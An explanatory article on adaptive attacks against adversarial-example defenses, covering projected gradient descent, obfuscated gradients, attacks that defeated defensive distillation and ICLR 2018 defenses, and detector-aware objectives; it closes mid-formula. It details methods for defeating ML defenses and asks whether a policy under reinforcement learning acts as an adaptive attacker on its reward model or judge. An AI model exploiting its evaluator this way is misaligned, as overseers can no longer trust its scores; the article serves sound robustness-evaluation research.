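# Adaptive attacks on defenses that passed fixed tests, and what they imply for AI evaluators

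## What does it mean for an attack to be adaptive?

In machine learning, an adaptive attack is an attempt to make a defended model fail, designed with that particular defense in mind. The idea comes from computer security. Researchers adopted it while studying image classifiers, where many published defenses withstood their own authors' attacks but failed when other people designed attacks for them. By 2019 this had happened so often that *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) could state that most papers proposing a defense soon turn out to be wrong about it.

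### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a program that assigns each input a label from a fixed list. An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each label, and its answer is the label with the highest probability. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability.

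An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a deep network misclassify it. They found the change by searching for the one that most increased the network's error. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different data, so the weakness was not specific to one training run. A familiar illustration, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses, shows a panda before and after such a change. The two pictures look identical to a person, but the network labels only the first correctly.

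Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, put the definition formally. Take an image $x$ with true label $c^*(x)$, and write $c(x)$ for the classifier's answer. An adversarial example $x'$ satisfies two conditions:

$$D(x, x') \text{ is small} \quad\text{and}\quad c(x') \neq c^*(x).$$

Here $D$ is a measure of distance between images. A common choice is the largest change to any single pixel, called the $\ell_\infty$ distance. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a typical limit is 0.031, about 8 steps on a scale of 256 brightness levels, and most people would not notice the difference. Requiring a small distance is a convention that suits images, but someone disguising a malicious program from a malware detector can rewrite as much of it as they like, as long as it still does its damage.

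### Threat models

A claim that a classifier is robust means little without a threat model, which sets limits on what an attacker may know, see and change. Without such limits, an attacker could make any classifier stop answering "panda" by replacing the panda with a bus. Carlini and colleagues divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

The attacker's goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). Their capabilities are usually defined by a limit on how much they can change the input, such as the 0.031 above. An attacker with white-box access knows the whole system, including the network's architecture, its weights and how the defense works. An attacker with black-box access knows none of this, but can often send inputs to the system and see its answers, either as full probabilities or as the top label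 alone. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses "gray-box" for anything in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

Athalye and colleagues' model of a complete claim in this style is 90% accuracy against changes of at most 0.031 per pixel when the attacker has full white-box access. Anyone can try to refute such a claim, but the attack must stay within its terms. If the claim covers changes only up to a certain distance, an attack that goes further may teach people something useful about the system, but it does not refute the claim. Athalye and colleagues reject one kind of limit, an artificial cap on how much computation the attacker can use. A defense that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes one second.

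### Projected gradient descent

White-box access matters so much because it lets the attacker compute the gradient, which training uses to change the weights and lower the loss. The attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient to change the image and raise the loss. For this purpose, the gradient is a list with one number per pixel, which measures how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter.

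Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a quick attack that takes a single step along this list. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as the standard attack of its type. For a limit $\varepsilon$ on the change to each pixel, the update is

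$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_t} L(x_t, y))\big),$$

where $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ the true label, $L$ the loss, $\alpha$ the step size and $B$ the set of all images within $\varepsilon$ of the original. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose a random starting image $x_0$ inside $B$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
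3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into $B$. For this distance measure, that means clipping any pixel that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value.
5. Repeat from the second step, often hundreds or thousands of times, and check whether the classifier now gives a wrong answer.

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.500, the limit is 0.031 and the step size is 0.010. If the random start puts the pixel at 0.505 and the gradient stays positive, it moves to 0.515, then 0.525. The next step would take it to 0.535, but the projection sets it back to 0.531, where it stays unless the gradient changes sign. The word "descent" can mislead because the attacker is increasing the loss, which is the same as descending its negative.

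This procedure may stop at a low local maximum of the loss and miss a higher one elsewhere in $B$, so attackers restart it from several random points. To test how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts around each of a handful of images. The runs ended at many different places, but their final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than projected gradient descent. The conjecture assumes that gradients guide the attacker toward higher loss. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine recent defenses seemed strong because their gradients failed to do this.

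### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack is one that the tester chooses without regard to the defense under test. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) calls such attacks "static". The simplest example is a set of altered images prepared once against an ordinary network and reused on every new defense. A published attack program run at its default settings is also fixed, because although it computes new images for each model, nobody has considered how the particular defense might interfere with it. Carlini and colleagues explain that such tests show little because people developed and tuned the existing attacks against existing defenses, so there is a good chance that the attacks will work badly on a new defense, regardless of how good that defense is.

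Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that the adversary constructs after the defender has completely specified the defense. The adversary uses knowledge of that defense and is limited only by the threat model. If the defender changes the defense in response to an attack, the old attack is no longer adaptive, and the attacker must start again with knowledge of the new version. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to the test set in ordinary machine learning, the data that a researcher holds back until the model is finished.

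Projected gradient descent can be used in both adaptive and non-adaptive attacks. For example, a defense might add a second network to reject suspicious images. The standard attack increases only the classifier's loss, so the second network may reject every image the attack produces. An attacker who has read the design adds the second network's score to the quantity being maximized, to find images that get past both networks. Both attacks use the same algorithm, but only the second is adaptive, because it tests the whole defense.

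Athalye and colleagues' definition and NIST's discussion, which places adaptive attacks within the white-box category, are both based on the attacker's knowledge of the defense. But an attacker who sees only the system's answers can use them as feedback, altering an input, checking whether the score moved the right way, keeping the alterations that helped, and repeating. This fits the input to the defense without the attacker seeing its design, so it makes sense to call it adaptive too.

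### Kerckhoffs's principle

The custom of giving the attacker the design comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers, and the second was that the system should need no secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without trouble. Cryptographers now use "Kerckhoffs's principle" to mean that a system should stay secure when everything about its design is known except the key. The mathematician Claude Shannon put it as "the enemy knows the system". A key is small and quick to replace, but a design passes through many hands and has no quick substitute once it leaks.

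Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to defenses against adversarial examples. They allow the defender to keep a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers that the defense draws afresh for each input meet both conditions, because an attacker who knows how the defense draws them still cannot predict the next draw. A single secret vector that the defense adds to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the output they expected from the output they got.

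One could reasonably object that real attackers seldom know this much or try this hard. NIST describes white-box assumptions as very strong and black-box attacks as the most practical kind. It also reports a study of a commercial detector for phishing web pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, whose creators had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images, without any optimization. A defense that stops such attackers may well be worth using. But its record against them gives little reason to expect that it would stop someone who studied it, and a general claim of robustness covers that person too.

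### Counting the strongest attack on each input

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. An evaluator with several attacks can compute it in two ways, which can give very different results. For example, a classifier might label all 100 test images correctly without an attack, while three attacks each succeed on a different 30 images.

| Attack | Images it turns wrong | Accuracy left |
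|---|---|---|
| First | 1–30 | 70% |
| Second | 31–60 | 70% |
| Third | 61–90 | 70% |
| Strongest attack on each image | 1–90 | 10% |

A report that lists the attacks separately and quotes the worst result would give 70%. Yet an attacker with all three programs can defeat the classifier on 90 images out of 100, simply by trying each program on each image and keeping whichever works. The figure that describes the classifier's position is 10%. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend taking the best attack for each image first and averaging afterwards:

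$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{a \in A} \text{correct}(a(x_i)).$$

$A$ is the set of attacks, $a(x_i)$ is the image that attack $a$ makes from $x_i$, and "correct" equals 1 if the classifier still gives the right label and 0 otherwise. An image counts toward the total only if the classifier gives the right label under every attack.

If all three attacks had succeeded on the same 30 images, the correct figure would have been 70%. The three averages are the same in both cases, so distinguishing the cases requires a record of the results for each image. This example is extreme. Carlini and colleagues observe that in practice the strongest single attack often comes very close to the per-image figure. They still prefer the per-image figure, partly because it avoids the common confusion of one defense looking better against attack X and another against attack Y. The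 comparison is fair only if both defenses and all the attacks fall under the same threat model.

### What a failed attack shows

Adding another attack to $A$ can lower the measured robust accuracy but never raise it. The robust accuracy measured with any finite set of attacks is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, which takes the minimum over every change the threat model permits. Computing that minimum exactly is usually infeasible for a classifier of realistic size.

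An attacker can refute a security claim with one successful attack within the threat model, but to establish the claim, a defender would have to show that no such attack can succeed, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. Herley's *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) describes the same asymmetry throughout computer security, where observation can show that a system is insecure but cannot show that an arbitrary system is secure.

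An attack may fail because no adversarial example exists within the limits, or because one exists and the attacker missed it through a programming error, a badly chosen loss or too few steps. Carlini and colleagues regard missed examples as very common, and cite a case in which a white-box attack needed a million steps. They suggest ways to make them less likely, such as doubling the number of steps to see whether more attacks succeed, or running a new attack on a defense that others have already broken. A failure after such checks is stronger evidence that no adversarial example exists, but how much stronger depends on the attacker's skill and effort. For some networks, a mathematical proof can rule out adversarial examples, but usually only within a stated distance of particular inputs.

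Random trials are a poor substitute for a determined attacker. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. An attacker who searches for the failure using gradients or feedback may find it in an afternoon.

### Evaluators and policies

An evaluator is anything that scores a model's outputs. It can be a reward model, which is a network trained to predict the outputs people prefer; a verifier, which checks whether an answer is right; or a language model acting as a judge. Developers use these scores as rewards to train models by reinforcement learning. The model in training, called the policy, produces some answers, the evaluator scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Then the cycle repeats. Before training, the developers may try the evaluator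 on a fixed test, a set of cases that they choose in advance and do not change in response to its scores. For example, they might check whether it correctly ranks 500 answers of known quality.

Nobody in this arrangement has to intend to fool the evaluator. But each adjustment to the policy is based on the evaluator's score, and a wrong answer that the evaluator overrates raises that score as effectively as a good one. Does a policy trained this way act like an adaptive attacker on its evaluator? If it does, even in part, how much can developers infer from a pass on a fixed test about the scores the evaluator will give once training has begun?

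## Why did defenses that hid their gradients fail?

Defensive distillation was an early and prominent defense that passed its authors' tests and then failed against an attack designed for it. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed it as a new way to train image classifiers. It changes the last step of the network. A classifier first computes one raw score per label, called a logit, and a function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

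$$F_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for label $i$, and $T$ is a constant called the temperature, normally 1. Raising the temperature brings the probabilities closer together, while lowering it pushes the largest one toward 1 and the rest toward 0.

1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on the training images and keep its probabilities as new labels. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
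3. Train a second network of the same design on these new labels, at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

Papernot and colleagues expected the softer labels to produce a smoother function, whose output would change less in response to small changes in the input. They tested this with a gradient-based attack that several of them had published earlier. The attack makes large changes to a few influential pixels, at most 112 per image, until the network gives a chosen wrong label. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, distillation at temperature 100 cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45%. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs in ten classes, the rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Accuracy on unaltered images barely changed.

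Papernot and colleagues also measured the average gradient for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Distillation at temperature 100 raised the number of images with an average gradient smaller than $10^{-40}$ from 8 to 7,908. They took this as evidence that the network had become less sensitive to its input.

### How the gradients vanished

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, gave a different explanation. During training at temperature 100, softmax divides every logit by 100. The network can still reach confident probabilities if its logits are about 100 times larger, so training makes them larger. When the defender sets the temperature back to 1, the division stops but the large logits remain. They found that the absolute values of an image's logits summed to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

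For example, if there are two labels and their logits differ by 5, softmax gives the less likely label a probability of about 0.0067. If they differ by 500, the probability is about $10^{-217}$. The smallest positive number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores 0. The gradient of the softmax output has this probability as a factor, so it becomes 0 too, and an attack that relies on the gradient has no direction to follow.

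But multiplying every logit by 100 does not change which one is largest, so the network gives the same answers as it would with logits of normal size, including wrong answers to adversarial examples. The attacker can therefore divide the logits by 100 before computing the gradient. Carlini and Wagner did this, made two other small changes to the attack, and got the label they wanted on 96.4% of MNIST images. The modified attack succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network. They cautioned that this comparison is not entirely fair, since they had tuned the changes to distilled networks, but it provides no evidence that distillation made the network harder to fool.

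A month later, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) presented three stronger attacks, one for each common measure of distance between images.

| Attack on a distilled MNIST network (temperature 100) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The attack in the original evaluation | 0.45% |
| The same attack after modification | 96.4% |
| Each of the three later attacks | 100% |

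The three attacks also succeeded every time on CIFAR-10. Under some distance measures, they had to change images more than they did on ordinary networks. For a randomly chosen wrong label, the average Euclidean distance rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10.

The clearest evidence comes from varying the temperature. In the original evaluation on MNIST, the attack's success rate fell from 91% at temperature 1 to about 25% at temperature 5 and 0.45% at temperature 100, so the defense appeared to grow stronger. But when Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their Euclidean attack, temperature had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the distance to the nearest adversarial example they could find. Raising the temperature had made the old attack fail more often without moving adversarial examples farther from the original inputs.

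Attackers could also avoid using the distilled network's gradients. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) used the term "gradient masking" for defenses that leave an attacker without a useful gradient. It described how to get around them by training a substitute network, finding adversarial examples for the substitute, and trying them on the defended network. Such transfer attacks worked on distilled networks.

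The defense's developers kept testing it for a while with existing attacks. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that it also stopped the fast gradient sign method, Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack. This was true, and the attack still failed when the logits were divided, for reasons Carlini and Wagner could not explain, but it was another fixed attack. By the next year, in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted that attackers could evade the original method. They wrote that it destroyed the gradients some attacks need instead of reducing the model's error, and proposed a variant meant to avoid this. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) later found that simpler attacks, older than Carlini and Wagner's, could also bypass distillation.

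### Shattered gradients

Athalye and colleagues found the same problem in many later defenses. They use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking caused by a defense's design rather than by what a network happens to learn in training. They describe three kinds, which require different attacks.

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, either because the defense includes a step without a usable derivative or because of numerical errors. For example, a defense may pass each image through a preprocessor $g$ before an ordinary classifier $f$, so the whole system computes $f(g(x))$. The preprocessor might round pixel values or compress the image to try to erase an attacker's small changes. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so the whole system's gradient is zero too.

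Athalye and colleagues' answer is backward pass differentiable approximation. Computing a gradient takes two passes through the system: a forward pass from the input to the output, and a backward pass that works out how each step affected the output. The attacker runs the real preprocessor on the forward pass and replaces it with a smooth function on the backward pass. Since a preprocessor has to leave the image recognizable, $g(x)$ is usually close to $x$, and the simplest replacement is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a derivative of 1. This gives

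$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

In other words, the attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the preprocessed image and applies it to the original one.

Take a classifier with two inputs that computes the score

$$s = 3g(x_1) - 2g(x_2) - 0.1,$$

where $g$ rounds to the nearest 0.1. It answers "panda" if the score is positive and "bus" if it is negative. At the point (0.46, 0.53), both inputs round to 0.5, and the score is $1.5 - 1.0 - 0.1 = 0.4$. The true gradient is zero because tiny changes to either input leave the rounded values alone. Projected gradient descent would see no reason to move.

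If the attacker replaces $g$ with the identity on the backward pass, the gradient is (3, −2). To lower the score, the attacker decreases the first input and increases the second. Changing each by 0.031 gives (0.429, 0.561). These values round to 0.4 and 0.6, so the score is $1.2 - 1.2 - 0.1 = -0.1$, and the answer changes to "bus".

The example also shows why the forward pass should keep the real preprocessor. If the attacker had replaced rounding with the identity on both passes, the score at the new point would have been $1.287 - 1.122 - 0.1 = 0.065$. This is still positive, so the attacker would have thought the attack had failed when it had succeeded. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing the step on both passes was useless against one defense they studied and many times less effective against another.

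The replacement can be any smooth function that resembles the original step, not just the identity. The gradients are only approximate, so the attack often needs more iterations, and it may fail if the resemblance is poor. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared several purifiers, which are preprocessors meant to remove adversarial changes. Blurring and JPEG compression stay close to the identity, so using the identity as the replacement works well on them. Diffusion-based purifiers add noise to an image and then use a generative network to remove it. They change even clean images considerably, so the identity works much less well as a replacement. A defender who tries only the identity and sees the attack fail has learned that the identity was a poor replacement, but has not shown that the purifier is robust.

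### Stochastic gradients

Some defenses make random choices each time they process an image, such as resizing it by a random amount or switching off random parts of the network. The gradient depends on those choices, so an attacker who computes it from a single run can easily change the image in the wrong direction. A change that fools the classifier on one run may also do nothing on the next.

The remedy is expectation over transformation. Instead of attacking one draw, the attacker increases the average loss over all the draws that the defense might make. If $t$ is a random transformation from a distribution $R$, the gradient of this average equals the average of the gradients, which the attacker can estimate from $k$ samples:

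$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim R}\big[L(f(t(x)), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(f(t_i(x)), y).$$

Suppose the true slope for a pixel is 1, and each draw adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3. The sign of the slope from a single draw is wrong about 37% of the time. Averaging over 10 draws reduces this to about 15%, and averaging over 100 draws reduces it to about 0.04%. The attacker needs to know how the defense makes its random choices but does not need to predict any of them.

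Athalye and colleagues ran the averaged attack with $k = 10$ against stochastic activation pruning, a defense that randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero. Its original evaluation used only an attack that takes a single gradient step. The averaged attack reduced the defense's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%. Because a random defense may answer correctly on one try and wrongly on the next, they also used a stricter criterion, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. Accuracy was still below 10%.

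Another defense resized each image at random and padded it with zeros. Its developers tested it with an attack fitted to a small set of resizings and paddings, which left 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack over a larger set as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran one by sampling from the full distribution, and accuracy fell to 0%, even though an attack again counted as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

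### Vanishing and exploding gradients

A defense may also process an image in many rounds, each using the output of the last. The gradient through the whole process is a product with one factor per round, so it can become too small or too large to be much use to an attacker. Over 100 rounds, a factor of 0.5 per round shrinks the gradient to about $10^{-30}$ of its original size, while a factor of 1.5 makes it about $4 \times 10^{17}$ times larger.

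Athalye and colleagues propose reparameterization for such cases. Suppose a preprocessor $g$ runs a long search for a "clean" image near its input, and a classifier $f$ labels the result. The attacker looks for a smooth function $h$ whose outputs the preprocessor leaves unchanged:

$$x = h(z), \qquad g(h(z)) = h(z).$$

For every such image, $f(g(x))$ equals $f(h(z))$. The attacker can then vary $z$ instead of the pixels and compute gradients without differentiating through the search.

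This approach suits Defense-GAN, a defense for MNIST. Defense-GAN uses a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into an image of a digit. The defense searches for the generated image closest to the input and classifies that image. An attacker can use the generator as $h$ and look for a generated image that resembles the original digit but gets the wrong label. Athalye and colleagues found such images. A perfect search would return them unchanged, so Defense-GAN with a perfect search would have 0% accuracy against this attack.

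The actual search is imperfect and altered some of these images enough to spoil the attack. Athalye and colleagues had to build a second attack with backward pass differentiable approximation, and it succeeded only 45% of the time. They also used that technique on PixelDefend, which moves an image toward nearby images to which a generative model assigns higher probability. The PixelDefend paper had claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and dismissed attacks on the complete system because of vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required. The attack reduced accuracy to 9%. The pairing of three problems with three techniques therefore suggests where to start, but the attacker may need to switch or combine techniques.

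### The ICLR 2018 case study

These attacks were part of a study of defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference. Athalye and colleagues selected the nine papers that claimed robustness against white-box attackers without a mathematical proof. They left out two defenses with proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness.

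"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" attacked each defense under the threat model in that defense's own paper. The attacker had white-box access and knew the distribution of any random choices the defense made, but not the draws themselves. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, the attack had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than producing just any wrong label.

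| Defense | Kind of obfuscation | Data | Limit on change | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 5% |
| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet | 0.005 (root mean square) | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0.031 | 0% |
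| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 0.005 (root mean square) | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 15% |

Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues count six of these as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. The 55% listed for Defense-GAN is its accuracy under an attack that succeeded 45% of the time. This doesn't mean Defense-GAN is stronger than adversarial training, listed at 47%, because Defense-GAN was tested on MNIST, a much easier task than CIFAR-10, and the limits on how much the attacks could change an image differed.

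The figures for thermometer encoding, input transformations and PixelDefend are for each defense alone, but all three had also been proposed in combination with adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80%. Under a suitable attack, the combination's accuracy was 30%, compared with about 50% for adversarial training without the encoding. The combined network had trained against a weaker attack that was not very effective against the encoding, so it was poorly prepared for a stronger one. Combining PixelDefend with adversarial training gave no improvement over adversarial training alone.

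Athalye and colleagues could not push accuracy below the claimed level for the two defenses that did not rely on hiding their gradients. Both used forms of adversarial training, which tries to correct the model's errors rather than hide them from the attacker. Cascade adversarial training kept only 15% accuracy, but its developers had tested it with a strong attack and claimed no more than they found.

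Nine papers from one conference cannot establish how common the problem was across the field. One of the seven, local intrinsic dimensionality, was a method for detecting adversarial examples and was not intended as a defense. It also failed in an unusual way, by missing adversarial examples that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence, even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector. Still, all nine papers had passed peer review and claimed that their methods resisted attackers who knew how they worked, and Athalye and colleagues broke most of these methods within the limits the papers had set.

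### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest an attack failed because of bad gradients. Each result would be impossible or very unlikely if the attack were working.

1. *A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.* An iterative attack can take many small steps and correct its course, so it should do better. If it does worse, it has probably become stuck.
2. *A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.* Someone with full access can do everything that someone without it can do. If the black-box attack wins, the extra information in the gradients is misleading the attacker.
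3. *An attack with no limit on the change fails on some images.* Without a limit, the attacker can replace the picture entirely, so some change must produce a wrong answer. The attack has simply not found it.
4. *Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack misses.* If 100,000 random changes within the limit include a successful one, an attack with useful gradients should have found one too.
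5. *Raising the limit does not raise the success rate.* Every change allowed under a small limit is also allowed under a larger one, so a significantly larger limit should give the attacker many more successes.

The thermometer encoding paper's own results had shown the second sign. Its adversarially trained model kept 80% accuracy under the paper's white-box attack but only 67% against adversarial images made on a different network.

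Recent papers often include these comparisons. *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) used the five signs as a checklist and reported that its defense passed every item; accuracy fell as low as 0% under larger limits. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) found that accuracy fell with larger limits and more steps, and that a black-box attack did worse than white-box ones. *Fluently Lying* (2026) studied an object detector built from a spiking network. It reported that transfer attacks had little effect while white-box attacks had a strong one, and argued that this was evidence against obfuscated gradients. It left query attacks and a full adaptive evaluation to future work.

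*DRIFT* (2025) added a more direct check. It moved each image a small distance in random directions and compared the measured change in the loss with the change that the computed gradient predicted. The two agreed closely. This check can catch an incorrect gradient, but a gradient can be correct at a point and still not help an attacker. In the rounding example, a very small move changes nothing and the computed gradient is zero, so prediction and measurement agree perfectly. To guard against that case, *DRIFT* also checked that the gradients had a reasonable size.

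Athalye and colleagues warn that the five signs may not cover every case of masked gradients. An attack designed for a particular defense could therefore still succeed even if the defense passes this fixed checklist by showing none of the signs. A defense that shows even one has almost certainly been poorly evaluated.

### Recurrences in 2025 and 2026

The original fault of defensive distillation has also turned up in undefended networks. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) examined classifiers for marks on voting ballots. After ordinary training, they often gave one label a probability of exactly 1 and the other exactly 0. The gradients rounded to zero, so some of the classifiers looked robust to standard attacks. A modified loss function overcame the problem.

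Purifiers have had mixed results. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a purifier based on image compression did well against attacks that computed gradients through it, but its accuracy collapsed under black-box attacks and backward pass differentiable approximation. Two other compression models, which produced more realistic images, lost only a little accuracy under the same adaptive attacks. For one of them, attacks using the true gradient were usually the strongest or close to it, as one would expect if the model was not hiding its gradients. *FlowPure* (2025) notes that researchers have frequently overestimated the robustness of diffusion-based purifiers, whose long chains of random steps can obfuscate gradients through both their length and their randomness.

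*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found the same pattern in privacy research. Model inversion attacks try to reconstruct training images from a trained network. Researchers had developed defenses that changed the gradients these attacks use, and kept testing the defenses with fixed attacks at fixed settings. Simple adaptive changes to the attacks recovered substantially more of the private images.

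In the most detailed recent case, the defense was the training method itself. Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning. The network was rewarded for guessing the correct label, and half of its guesses during training were random. On CIFAR-10 images attacked with projected gradient descent, it was 56% accurate, compared with 5% for an ordinarily trained network. Its accuracy on unaltered images was only slightly lower, at 88.5% compared with about 91%.

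Measurements of the gradients suggest why. On the ordinary network, successive steps of the attack pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. On the reinforcement-trained network, the similarity was about −0.2, so the steps partly undid one another. Its gradients were also about a sixth as large, so each step gained less.

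Other attacks removed nearly all of the advantage:

| Test on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 5.00% | 55.77% |
| A version from the AutoAttack package | 15.42% | 16.71% |
| Images made by attacking an ordinary network | 5.81% | 8.29% |

The last row shows the second warning sign. Adversarial images made on another network fooled the reinforcement-trained classifier far more often than images made using its own gradients. Zou and colleagues say that reinforcement learning made adversarial examples harder to find but did not remove them.

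They make a stronger claim for combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training. The combined network kept 36.27% accuracy under the AutoAttack version of projected gradient descent, compared with 24.87% for adversarial training alone. But it also showed the second warning sign, since its accuracy was about 47% when they ran projected gradient descent on the network itself and only 22.56% on images made by attacking an ordinary adversarially trained network. At least some of its apparent strength under the direct attack therefore came from poor gradients.

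The claim has been tested adaptively only in part. Zou and colleagues call AutoAttack adaptive because it adjusts its optimization as it runs, but it is a standard package not designed for reinforcement-trained classifiers. The transfer attack is closer to an adaptive one, and they describe it as the natural choice for an attacker who knows how the network was trained. They leave designing attacks specifically for these networks to future work. The combined defense may have a real advantage, but its figures are upper bounds from attacks that take little account of how it works.

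*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (October 2026) describes a defense that obfuscates gradients on purpose. It targets attackers who cannot see the network and estimate its gradient from the scores it returns. The defense alters those scores so that the estimate points consistently in a wrong direction. The paper reports that the defense held against two adaptive attacks, counting the more successful one in each case. One of them, expectation over transformation, averages away random noise, but as the paper points out, averaging does not remove a consistent bias. The other is a more relevant test because it tries to estimate and exploit patterns in a defense. However, both attacks came from earlier papers. An attacker who knew this particular defense would try to learn the direction of the bias and correct for it.

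## How is an attack fitted to a particular defense?

Fitting an attack to a defense mostly means changing the attack's objective, the quantity it is designed to raise or lower, so that a good value means the whole defense has failed. The search algorithm can often stay the same. Detectors of adversarial examples provided the first large set of cases. By 2017, so many attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had failed that some researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked all ten detection methods from the first seven papers to propose them.

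### Adding the detector to the objective

Three of the ten methods used a second neural network, trained to tell altered images from natural ones. Zhitao Gong and colleagues had proposed one of these. It caught 98% of adversarial digits on MNIST when the attacker ignored it. To attack it, Carlini and Wagner joined the classifier and the detector into a single function $G$. Its first $N$ outputs are the classifier's logits for the $N$ labels, unchanged. It also has one extra output, which stands for "adversarial":

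$$G(x)_{N+1} = \big(1 + d(x)\big)\, m(x).$$

Here $m(x)$ is the classifier's largest logit, and $d(x)$ is the detector's score, which is positive for images it rejects. Suppose the classifier gives an altered panda a logit of 4 for "panda" and 6 for "bus". If the detector returns 0.5, the extra output is $1.5 \times 6 = 9$, the largest of the three, and the system rejects the image. If the detector returns −0.5, the extra output is 3, and the system answers "bus". So an attacker who makes "bus" the largest output of $G$ has fooled both the classifier and the detector.

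The attacker can now treat $G$ as an ordinary classifier with one more label. Carlini and Wagner used their earlier Euclidean attack, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label $t$:

$$\text{minimize}\quad \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} G(x')_i - G(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

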